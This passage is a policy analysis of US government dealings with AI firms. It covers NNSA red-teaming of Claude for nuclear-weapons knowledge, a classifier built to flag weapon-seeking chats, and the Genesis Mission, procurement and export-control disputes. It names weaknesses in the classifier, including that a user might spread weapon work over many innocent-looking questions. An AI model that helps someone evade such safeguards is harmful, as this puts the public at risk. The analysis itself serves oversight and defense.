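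Los Alamos has most of the practical control over its copy of o3. OpenAI could not switch it off remotely, although the agreement may oblige the laboratory to stop using it under some conditions. The laboratory still depends on OpenAI for newer models, and its scientists would have little reason to keep using o3 for long if colleagues on unclassified networks had much better ones. Neither party has published the agreement, so it is unclear whether Los Alamos is entitled to new versions, is allowed to train o3 further on weapons data, or pays for the model.

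### Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge

Anthropic could not tell on its own whether Claude could provide dangerous information about nuclear weapons. If Claude gave a plausible answer about the inside of a warhead, Anthropic's engineers would not know whether it was correct, and the people who did know could not legally tell them.

Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024, six months before President Biden ordered the agency to build up its ability to test AI models. NNSA's experts "red-teamed" Claude, meaning they tried to make it misbehave, to find out whether it could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet, and by November they were testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke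 info* (2024).

The experts worked in a Top Secret environment, with help from Anthropic's existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic thought it was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment. The questions had to be secret as well as the answers, because asking about a particular measurement reveals that it matters.

Marina Favaro, who runs Anthropic's national security policy work, told WIRED that after the pilot NNSA had tested successive Claude models in "their secure cloud environment" (Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*). NNSA could therefore ask Claude anything without showing Anthropic its questions, and Anthropic learned only what the agency decided to report.

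Anthropic has not published what NNSA found. The later decision to build a safeguard suggests that both organizations thought nuclear misuse was worth guarding against, but it doesn't show that Claude produced any dangerous information.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic announced the safeguard on August 21, 2025 (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)). It is a classifier that tries to distinguish someone seeking help with a nuclear weapon from someone asking about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Blocking every conversation about nuclear physics would be simpler, but it would also block engineering students' legitimate questions.

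NNSA used what it had learned from a year of red-teaming to write a list of warning signs. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and used examples from NNSA to generate several hundred artificial test questions, some worrying and some harmless. It ran the classifier on these questions and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic made adjustments based on the feedback, and the two repeated the process.

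Under this arrangement, NNSA could tell Anthropic that a question was worrying without explaining the physics behind the concern. Anthropic did not have to show the government its customers' conversations, because the test questions were artificial. In FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, a spokesperson said the company had used more than 300 generated prompts to protect users' privacy.

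The classifier's main weakness is that it can check only for the warning signs NNSA was willing to share. Some of the most revealing questions about weapon design may be too sensitive for NNSA to share, and the classifier could miss them unless they resembled the signs it was given.

### How accurate is it?

In Anthropic's preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons questions it was supposed to catch and didn't wrongly flag any of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

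The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a worrying question it missed. Those errors were 3.8% of all the questions and 5.2% of the worrying ones, so about 73% of the questions must have been worrying (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a test of 300 questions, that would be about 219 worrying questions and 81 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed 11 of the worrying ones.

A perfect score on about 80 harmless questions is encouraging, but it does not rule out a significant error rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless questions would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In ordinary use, unlike in the test, nearly all questions about nuclear subjects are harmless. If Claude's users had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 dangerous ones, the classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and, at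 a 1% error rate, raise 1,000 false alarms.

Anthropic also adjusted the classifier after seeing its results on test questions. If the published figures come from the same questions, they probably overstate how well it works. Anthropic's description does not mention a separate set of questions held back for the final test.

The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the coverage. Anthropic corrected this with a second tool that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which makes the context clearer. Anthropic did not publish an error rate for real conversations.

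As evidence that the classifier works in practice, Anthropic said it had caught some of the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair surprise test, but the testers used deliberately alarming prompts. Someone really trying to build a weapon might spread the work over many innocent-looking questions.

### Is there anything to protect?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude would not help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argued that a model is limited to the information in its training data, and that the classifier is therefore pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

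She is right that a classifier can't stop Claude from revealing something it doesn't know. But building a nuclear weapon doesn't necessarily require current secrets. The basic science is about 80 years old, and much of it is public. A model might help by explaining it, correcting mistakes, or connecting facts from many sources. The classifier also detects people's intentions, so it could alert Anthropic to someone seeking help with a weapon even if Claude's answers were useless.

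NNSA can best judge how much Claude would help someone trying to build a nuclear weapon, because its experts know the correct answers. Its findings might settle much of this argument, but publishing them in detail could show would-be bomb makers which of Claude's answers to trust.

### Who controls the safeguard

NNSA gained a warning system on a popular commercial product without needing a new law or having to read people's conversations. Anthropic gained expertise it could not easily hire, and it could tell customers and politicians that the government's nuclear specialists had checked its work.

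Anthropic controls the classifier and decides how many conversations it checks and what to do about the people it flags. According to Anthropic, NNSA advised on what to look for and checked test results. Anthropic also planned to share its methods with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but those companies could choose whether to use them.

NNSA controlled the test questions and the testing environment, and Anthropic decided what to do with the feedback. The agreement was voluntary, and Anthropic has not said that NNSA could delay the release of a model that failed. A government would need a contract or a law to have that power.

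### Claude at Livermore

By February 2026, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Lawrence Berkeley, a Department of Energy laboratory that does not design weapons, was also using or testing Claude.

Livermore used Claude for its own work, whereas NNSA's red team tested it for faults. Livermore's scientists also shared Venado, a classified machine that ran OpenAI's o3, with Los Alamos and Sandia. The laboratory therefore had access to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it some protection if one company stopped supplying it. But because Venado was classified, people who used Claude for everyday unclassified work could not simply move that work there.

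Axios did not report how many people at Livermore used Claude, what they used it for, or what restrictions Anthropic placed on them. The figure of nearly 10,000 potential users is therefore weak evidence of how much the laboratory depended on Claude.

### NNSA stops work

When Anthropic joined the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, it cited the nuclear classifier as an example of its past work and said it wanted to expand its existing arrangements with the department.

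Instead, NNSA stopped the work after President Trump ordered agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NNSA told its teams in early March to "pause work" it funded that used an Anthropic model, and it issued stop-work orders to the company. Such orders suspend work under a contract without ending it. NNSA issued more than one, which suggests it had several formal arrangements with Anthropic.

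An NNSA spokesperson said more broadly that the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). As worded, the pause would also cover NNSA-funded projects at Livermore that used Claude.

Trump's order was meant to end the government's reliance on Anthropic, so it was a poor fit for NNSA's safety testing. The red team was checking whether Claude, which millions of people could still buy, might help someone build a nuclear weapon, and this did not involve relying on it. Stopping the tests would leave Claude just as available to the public, and the government would know less about it. Anthropic could keep running the classifier, which it operated, but would have lost NNSA's advice on improving it.

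The pause covered much of the month before Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, a period when testing a new model would have been especially useful. It is unclear whether NNSA had been able to test Mythos by the time of the announcement.

### What resumed

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on March 26, barred agencies from enforcing Trump's order or anything they had done in response to it, and required them to withdraw any instructions to staff and contractors implementing it. Lin delayed the injunction by seven days, so from April 2 NNSA could no longer enforce the pause or the stop-work orders. The government had to report by April 6 on what it had done to comply.

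The General Services Administration publicly reversed its ban on Anthropic's technology, saying it was restoring the technology to its previous status and would offer Claude models in its chat service for staff. NNSA does not appear to have made a similar announcement about the testing, the classifier or Livermore.

In her final decision in August, Lin ruled that the Department of Energy's orders were unlawful because the department had issued them to carry out Trump's directive. Government lawyers had argued that choosing between AI models was only "internal IT housekeeping" by the agencies. Lin disagreed because the orders immediately affected Anthropic, which lost those agencies as customers and could no longer seek new work from them.

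The government told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, which she attributed to the injunction. So Anthropic's agreements with NNSA probably remained in effect at least until the August ruling. The D.C. Circuit's September decision did not revive the stop-work orders, because the designation it upheld applies to the Pentagon's purchases, not the Department of Energy's.

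The rulings removed the legal barrier to resuming work, but they do not oblige NNSA to use Claude. Lin allowed agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and NNSA could also keep a contract but give the company little work. The people who ran the tests may also have switched to other companies' models in the meantime.

NNSA had tested Claude in its own secure cloud, where Anthropic could not watch the agency's experts or easily interrupt them. This protected the work from a dispute with Anthropic, but the president could still order the agency to stop.

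## The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. He wanted the Department of Energy to build a national AI platform for science that would combine the government's data and supercomputers with technology from private companies. The department already had an OpenAI model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos and had tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

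The program's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies.

### What Trump ordered

In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump compared the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the energy secretary to set up and run an American Science and Security Platform. The platform would give researchers supercomputers, secure cloud computing, foundation models for particular fields of science, robotic laboratories, and AI agents that can evaluate experiments and automate routine steps.

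The government's most distinctive contribution is data. Trump called its scientific datasets the largest collection in the world. Commercial models learn a great deal from published papers, but a laboratory may hold decades of measurements that nobody outside has seen. AI companies could therefore gain access to useful data from the program, as well as sales.

Trump set a series of deadlines:

| Task | Time allowed | Due date |
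|---|---|---|
| List at least 20 scientific challenges | 60 days | January 23, 2026 |
| Identify available computing, including from industry | 90 days | February 22, 2026 |
| Choose the first datasets and models | 120 days | March 24, 2026 |
| Review robotic laboratories | 240 days | July 22, 2026 |
| Seek to demonstrate the platform | 270 days | August 21, 2026 |
| Send the president a first annual report | One year | November 24, 2026 |

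The August deadline required the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability on a single challenge, and only if Congress had provided the money. One successful demonstration would satisfy the order even if most scientists still couldn't use the platform.

### Terms for outside partners

Trump also told the secretary to set up ways of working with companies and other outsiders that have advanced AI, data, computing power or scientific expertise. These could include cooperative research and development agreements, which are contracts for joint research, and partnerships at user facilities, where outside researchers get time on a laboratory's equipment. The partnerships must protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit". To make them possible, the secretary has to produce:

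- standard agreements, including terms for using data and sharing models;
- clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells the results, and on protecting trade secrets;
- strict rules for outsiders' access to data, models and computers, covering cybersecurity, classification, privacy and export controls;
- procedures for vetting everyone who wants to use the platform.

This is a sensible list of subjects, but it leaves the department to decide the terms. For example, Trump asked for an ownership policy that covers discoveries from AI-directed experiments. Suppose a company's model proposes a new alloy, a robot at a national laboratory makes it, and a university team finds that it resists corrosion. The company, the laboratory's managing contractor and the university could all claim part ownership. US patents require a human inventor, which might weaken the company's claim if it supplied only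 the model. Partners can settle such questions in advance, but Trump didn't indicate what share the public should get.

He also set no deadline for these four tasks, although he set several for building the platform. Nobody can sue to enforce the order. A university that thought a partnership favored a supplier could complain that the partnership failed to maximize public benefit, but it would need some other law to sue.

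The security provisions cover who gets access and what data they can see. They don't require anyone to check whether a model's scientific answers are right, or whether the model would help with dangerous research. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) pointed to biotechnology, where the same work can often produce either a treatment or a weapon, and saw the order as an opportunity to modernize oversight. The robotic laboratories make oversight more pressing, because a robot that carries out a model's instructions could supply the practical skill an amateur lacks. Preventing misuse would then depend heavily on how well the department vetted its users.

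The order also doesn't address AI companies' usage policies. Trump neither asked for the "any lawful use" clause that Defense Secretary Hegseth demanded for the Pentagon six weeks later nor promised to respect the companies' limits. The program's challenges include speeding up the design of weapons systems, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026), so the omission matters. A company that forbids weapons design could supply a model for battery research and stay out of the weapons projects if its agreement with the department allowed it to choose.

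### The 24 memorandums

On December 18, 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy announced that it had signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. Besides the four frontier AI companies, they included chipmakers, cloud providers and XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions. In the announcement, Kratsios called the agreements "24 new research partnerships."

OpenAI described a more tentative arrangement, in which its memorandum with the Department of Energy set up a framework for sharing information, coordinating work and discussing "potential follow-on agreements". The two sides might exchange technical expertise and explore subjects such as fusion energy, but any project would need a separate agreement with its own scope and rules. By this account, OpenAI had committed to talks, with no promise by either side that the department would get or buy a model.

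When they signed, Amazon was already developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory, while Radical AI, a New York company that uses AI and robots to run experiments, had no active project with the department. Radical AI's chief executive said the company "went back and forth" to tailor the memorandum to its expertise, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. The 24 memorandums are therefore not all the same, and one company's description of its own may not apply to the others.

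The frontier companies' early offers were mostly general. OpenAI wanted more scientists at the national laboratories to use its models alongside their existing tools. Anthropic wanted to expand its arrangements with the department. Google and xAI also signed, but the department's announcement doesn't describe what either would provide.

The department promised that anything produced for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means that it would not depend on one company's technology. This could limit suppliers' power, and the Pentagon wants modular systems for the same reason. The principle is useful, though a team that has spent a year adapting its software to one model will still find it inconvenient to switch.

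There appears to be no public list of which memorandums led to contracts. Some signers have since contributed products or won a role in research projects, but they could have done either without signing a memorandum.

### What the companies contributed

Companies made firmer offers through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in 2026 to bring them together with universities and laboratories. On October 8, the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1 billion and $500 million, together more than 60% of the total, and OpenAI pledged $200 million, about 8%.

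Anthropic and Google contributed too, though Wilkinson gives no amounts for them. She names only five of the 11 companies, and xAI isn't one of the five.

In February, Trump said that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. Eight months later, after a court had ruled his order unlawful, the White House was advertising a package of contributions that included Anthropic's. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remained in force, but it didn't stop the company from helping the Department of Energy. Anthropic's contribution doesn't establish whether NNSA has resumed its own work with the company, because a company can give credits to civilian scientists without having any role at the weapons laboratories.

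By late November, the industry total had reached $2.5 billion. None of the reports suggests that the department can spend this like an appropriation. A credit entitles researchers to a certain amount of a company's service, normally at a price the company sets. If the company values the credits at list price and has idle chips, its gift may cost it far less than the announced figure.

Microsoft gave more detail about a separate announcement in July. Its $60 million consisted of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support. Burt called the total "a mere drop in the bucket". The $20 million would pay for help with expanding and adopting cloud and AI services, which would benefit both the scientists and Microsoft's future sales.

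*Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports that the companies contribute in the hope of later revenue. This is not improper, and the department would have trouble getting so much help otherwise, but it makes the $2.5 billion look more like a marketing budget than a donation. When the credits run out, the laboratories will have to decide whether to pay full price for tools their scientists have come to rely on.

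### The government's own money

The department announced $320 million for the mission in December 2025, a week before the memorandums. In March 2026 it offered $293 million for research on 21 of its challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. It selected the first 278 projects in July, roughly one for every 18 submissions.

Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits among the participants in the competition's first awards, partly because large teams had to include a private partner and the department encouraged small teams to find one. However, these figures count participants rather than funding, and a company that lends a team some software may receive little or none of the grant.

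In October the department added 12 larger "Phase II" projects and six smaller ones, bringing its total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). (The department now calls AI "Super Intelligence" in its announcements.) The Phase II projects shared $159 million, or about $13 million each. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that another $96 million went to early-career researchers.

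Kratsios announced a much larger sum at a summit in July, when he said federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. FedScoop later counted around 15 agencies. It is unclear how much of this money is new, because an agency that joins the mission can count research it was already planning or move money from other research. Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The suspicion is understandable, because Congress has provided much less money than the announcements imply.

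The White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. That is about 39% of the request, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. As of November 23, Congress had not passed a budget for the year, and a temporary measure was keeping the department at its 2026 funding level until December 11.

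Gil told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that the program is "limited by funding" and can't yet have as large an impact as it should. He has an obvious interest in asking for more, but the funding figures support his claim. The Senate's figure is less than a fifth of what the companies have pledged, though this comparison may exaggerate the gap because the pledges may be spread over several years, as Microsoft's is. The program still depends so heavily on its suppliers' generosity that it would struggle to refuse their terms.

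The department raised the number of Genesis Mission challenges from 26 to 33 and added a plan to deploy a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that can correct its own errors, by 2028.

### Half of a supercomputer

The mission's first new supercomputer is Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Its more than 4,000 chips came from AMD, which invested in the machine together with the department. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Lux for the department, calls this arrangement a "unique public-private partnership model".

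Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node-hour is one hour on one of its 500 or so nodes. Half are for the Genesis Mission, and half are for organizations that pay for access and can keep their work proprietary. AMD will use some of the paid half for development and testing and offer some to public or private partners of its choice.

Customers must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 40 nodes continuously. The paid half provides 875,000 node-hours over that period, enough for five minimum-size customers, or fewer after AMD takes its share. The minimum suits large companies, but a startup or university department would probably have to find computing time elsewhere.

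Under the deal, the government quickly got a large machine, Lux, which it keeps on its own site and runs with its own contractor's staff. Lux ranked 14th among the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2026. In a dispute, AMD could not remove it as easily as it could cancel a cloud account. In return, AMD got a prominent place to test its chips and show them to customers.

AMD says that Lux and Discovery, a more powerful machine due to follow it, represent a combined $1 billion of private and public money. It doesn't break that sum down by source or by machine, so its share of the cost of Lux is unclear. Reserving half of Lux's capacity for paid use seems fair if AMD paid for half of the machine, but would be very generous to AMD if it paid for a tenth, unless the fees from paying customers made up the difference.

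Lux, too, is only partly a product of the Genesis Mission. Oak Ridge announced it on October 27, 2025, four weeks before Trump signed the Genesis Mission order. The department can fairly say that Lux now serves the mission, but it would probably have had the machine anyway.

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is due to get bigger machines through a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Argonne's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Solstice, which will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Equinox, which will have 10,000. The department didn't disclose the cost or a delivery date for Solstice, according to E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*. Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, but in November the department credited the mission with deploying its first supercomputer,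 meaning Lux. This suggests that Equinox was late or that the department didn't count it.

These partnerships supply computers rather than frontier models. Researchers can use Lux to train their own models or run any model whose weights they have. They would need the weights of GPT or Claude to run either on Lux. Los Alamos has the weights of OpenAI's o3, but the credits that the companies have pledged do not necessarily include access to weights. Lux's current security level covers export-controlled research but not classified work, which must stay on machines such as Venado at Los Alamos.

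### One year on

The department unveiled its platform during the first year, but it is not clear whether it met the August 21 date for demonstrating an initial capability. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), published for the anniversary, opens by listing the year's milestones as the 297 projects at 369 institutions, the companies' $2.5 billion and the deployment of Lux. The list does not mention scientists using the platform to solve one of the challenges, which would have been more impressive than any of these milestones.

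The systems exist as separate parts. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission* names the American Science Cloud as the program's cornerstone, alongside Lux, Discovery and a network of automated laboratories. Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets usable by AI would still take "a huge amount of effort". That is a serious limitation, since the data is the main thing the government has that the companies don't. An AI model can't learn much from thirty years of measurements if each laboratory used a different format and the columns are undocumented.

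There are few scientific results to report yet, and the department's examples are mostly plans. A team led by Brookhaven National Laboratory intends to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours, which would help engineers decide where to expand the grid. Another team, led by Idaho National Laboratory with 32 partners, will apply AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants.

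AMD cites a completed project in which researchers cut the time needed to analyze plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute. However, AMD sells the chips used in the work, and the researchers used Frontier, an Oak Ridge supercomputer that has been running since 2022. Faster analysis is also only a step toward a discovery.

The first teams won their awards in July, and few research projects produce much in four months, so this evidence doesn't show that the program has failed. The annual report that Trump ordered should be more informative than the fact sheet, because it has to cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". But the report goes to the president, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

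### Capability without ownership

The best argument for the Genesis Mission is that the government can have a strong AI capability without owning a frontier AI company. It has never owned the companies that make the chips in its supercomputers, yet the national laboratories have led the world in scientific computing for long periods. Under Trump's plan, the Department of Energy would run the platform, control access to the data and decide which problems to work on. Companies would supply models, and if one withdrew, scientists could turn to another.

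Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Trump's February order interrupted the company's work with the department, but the Genesis Mission continued with so many other suppliers that no single company could have stopped it by leaving. Anthropic was contributing again by October.

The argument is strongest for data and computers. The department has real control over both, although it sometimes gives up part of a machine to get it built, as with AMD's half of Lux. With frontier models, it can mainly choose among suppliers. It could replace OpenAI with Google, but if every supplier raised its prices or made the same demand about who owns the results, the department could not get a model of the same quality elsewhere.

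*DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the department asked researchers and companies for advice on an initiative to build open-weight models. The government could keep such a model without the risk of a supplier withdrawing it, and laboratories could train it further on their own data. A fairly narrow model might be good enough for many kinds of research. But training one that could compete with the best commercial models would be very expensive, and the department would have to pay for it from a budget that Congress has already declined to expand as requested.

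## Government powers and rules outside the contracts

The US government both buys AI from these companies and regulates them, so it can do more than look for another supplier when it dislikes a company's terms. It used its regulatory power heavily in June 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2 and a memorandum on national security AI on June 5. On June 12, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

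### The June memorandum

Trump addressed the June 5 memorandum, NSPM-11, to cabinet secretaries and other officials, so it doesn't bind companies directly. It applies to what the White House calls the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role, which would include NNSA. An AI company takes on new duties only when an agency writes them into a contract or uses another legal power. A company can't sue the government for ignoring the memorandum, because Trump specified that it creates no enforceable rights.

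The most important rule requires agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to disable or secretly change a system the military depends on. A company's promise not to do so would not be enough if the company still could.

Claude Gov already met this test, because Anthropic cannot access a model once it is deployed. OpenAI's classified agreement, signed the same day Trump expelled Anthropic as a supplier, fits the rule less well, at least as OpenAI describes it. OpenAI runs classifiers around the model, can update them and claims full discretion over them. When a classifier blocks a request, it prevents someone from using the system, though only for that request. The Pentagon could solve this by approving each update or running the classifiers itself, but either step would weaken a protection that OpenAI advertised.

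Agencies have some discretion over how strictly they apply the rule. For instance, the word "materially" might exempt a routine change to a filter. But the White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), omits that word and refers to modifying a system "without prior approval".

The memorandum contains no "any lawful use" clause. Government lawyers could still argue that a usage policy like Anthropic's lets a company "prevent use" of a model, because an officer who follows the contract won't use the model for a banned purpose. That reading is strained, since the words seem to be about technical interference, but the D.C. Circuit later read "manipulate" about as broadly. The memorandum doesn't require a company to supply its next model, which is what the Pentagon would most need after a dispute.

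As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against Trump's policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include urgent operations, sharing intelligence about threats, and testing, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. A testing exception would have fit NNSA's work on Claude, which stopped in March because Trump's February order had no such exception.

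The Council on Foreign Relations describes contract termination as the last resort for enforcing the ban on kill switches. Termination is a weak penalty when the agency has no good alternative to the contractor, and the Pentagon took more than six months to replace Claude. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had criticized "regulation by contract", told Breaking Defense that the government clearly wanted to be able to remove contractors more easily. "I'm waiting to see what that looks like in a clause," she said. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, also thought the result would depend on the contracts officials write.

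Trump gave Defense Secretary Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The clause OpenAI published from its existing contract bars its model from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Hegseth could therefore narrow or widen that limit without negotiating with OpenAI, by removing or adding such requirements in the directive.

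### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that its main section gives the president three powers:

- He can make a company fill the government's orders before anyone else's. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software.
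- He can make a company accept a contract, if he finds it capable of doing the work.
- He can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary.

The first power would give the Pentagon faster access to the same Claude that other customers buy. The Pentagon would need the broader powers, which courts have hardly tested, to get Claude on different terms. According to James Baker, a former military appeals judge, the government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War but has rarely used it since.

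Anthropic would have had difficulty arguing that the Defense Production Act doesn't cover AI at all, because President Biden had already used another part of it to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights. But Biden was demanding information, while Hegseth was threatening to dictate what a company sold.

Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might make. The milder one is for the same model without the usage policy. The government would call this an existing product on new terms. Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell anyone a version without them. The regulations normally let a company refuse a compulsory order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, which helps Anthropic. But the Commerce Department can override both exceptions.

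Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans toward the government because the allocation power is broadly worded. The California court's later findings also support the government's description of the product, because if the usage policy is "a purely contractual limit", removing it does not change the model's weights.

The harsher demand, to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses certain tasks, looks much more like an order for a new product. Baker argues that Congress would have clearly authorized such orders if it had meant to allow them. The Supreme Court has also become more skeptical of claims to broad powers under vague statutes, as in its ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs. However, the act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology, which supports the government's position.

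The closest precedent is the FBI's effort in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge refused the government's request because Congress had not granted the power. The FBI relied on a much older and vaguer law than the Pentagon would, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position. But forcing a company to train away a model's limits might violate the First Amendment if training is a form of expression, and courts have not settled that question.

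An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said it would be unprecedented for the government to use the Defense Production Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

So the act might well have let the Pentagon use Claude without the usage policy, but it probably would not have provided a version of Claude that refused fewer requests. Even if the Pentagon had won on retraining, the results could have been disappointing. A court can order engineers to train a model, but it would struggle to tell whether they had done their best work, and the Pentagon would need new versions several times a year.

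Violating an order under the act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. He pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was frightening enough. But Anthropic refused, and by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply chain designation, Lawfare reported.

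### Export controls and the withdrawal of Fable 5

In June, the Commerce Department took faster action against Anthropic's two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5.

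The ban applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the models altogether, possibly because a company that serves millions of people over the internet can't easily establish each user's nationality. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the episode as the worst kind of licensing, "arbitrary" and imposed after the fact. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Some observers suspected that officials were less worried about the model than eager to punish the company for its dispute with the Pentagon. The suspicion was understandable, because a judge had found in March that Anthropic was likely to prove retaliation.

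Spite is a less complete explanation given what happened to OpenAI two weeks later. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. The company objected to making such vetting permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), but said that cooperating was the best way to get the models to more people. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and still had to limit its release, which suggests that officials had a real concern about powerful models. They did treat the two companies differently, though, making a request of OpenAI before its launch and giving Anthropic an order after its own.

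This power matters to the Pentagon's suppliers because it can affect their commercial business. Anthropic could afford to lose a prototype agreement with $2 million committed to it, but a long delay in selling its best model while competitors sold theirs would hurt any frontier company. Companies negotiating military contracts will have export controls in mind even if officials don't mention them.

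### A voluntary framework that nobody may read

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, was supposed to make early government access more orderly. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, it gave officials until August 1 to decide how to identify "covered frontier models" and to set up a voluntary process for giving the government access to them for 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

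Just Security, an online law journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further. A compulsory permit needs a statute, and the order cites none. The events of June show how officials can press companies for early access without such a statute. They can make a voluntary request under the order, while companies know that the Commerce Department has used a separate legal power against a model it disliked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same view from the other side of politics.

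"De facto" is a fair description for June, but there is less evidence for the months since because the government has kept the rules secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the framework was complete. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text four days later and then sued for it.

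On October 30, the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld records, which includes a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Officials withheld it partly under an exemption that mainly protects internal advice and drafts, even though they had described the framework's rules as final. Protect Democracy had also asked what legal authority the framework rests on and which "trusted partners" take part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

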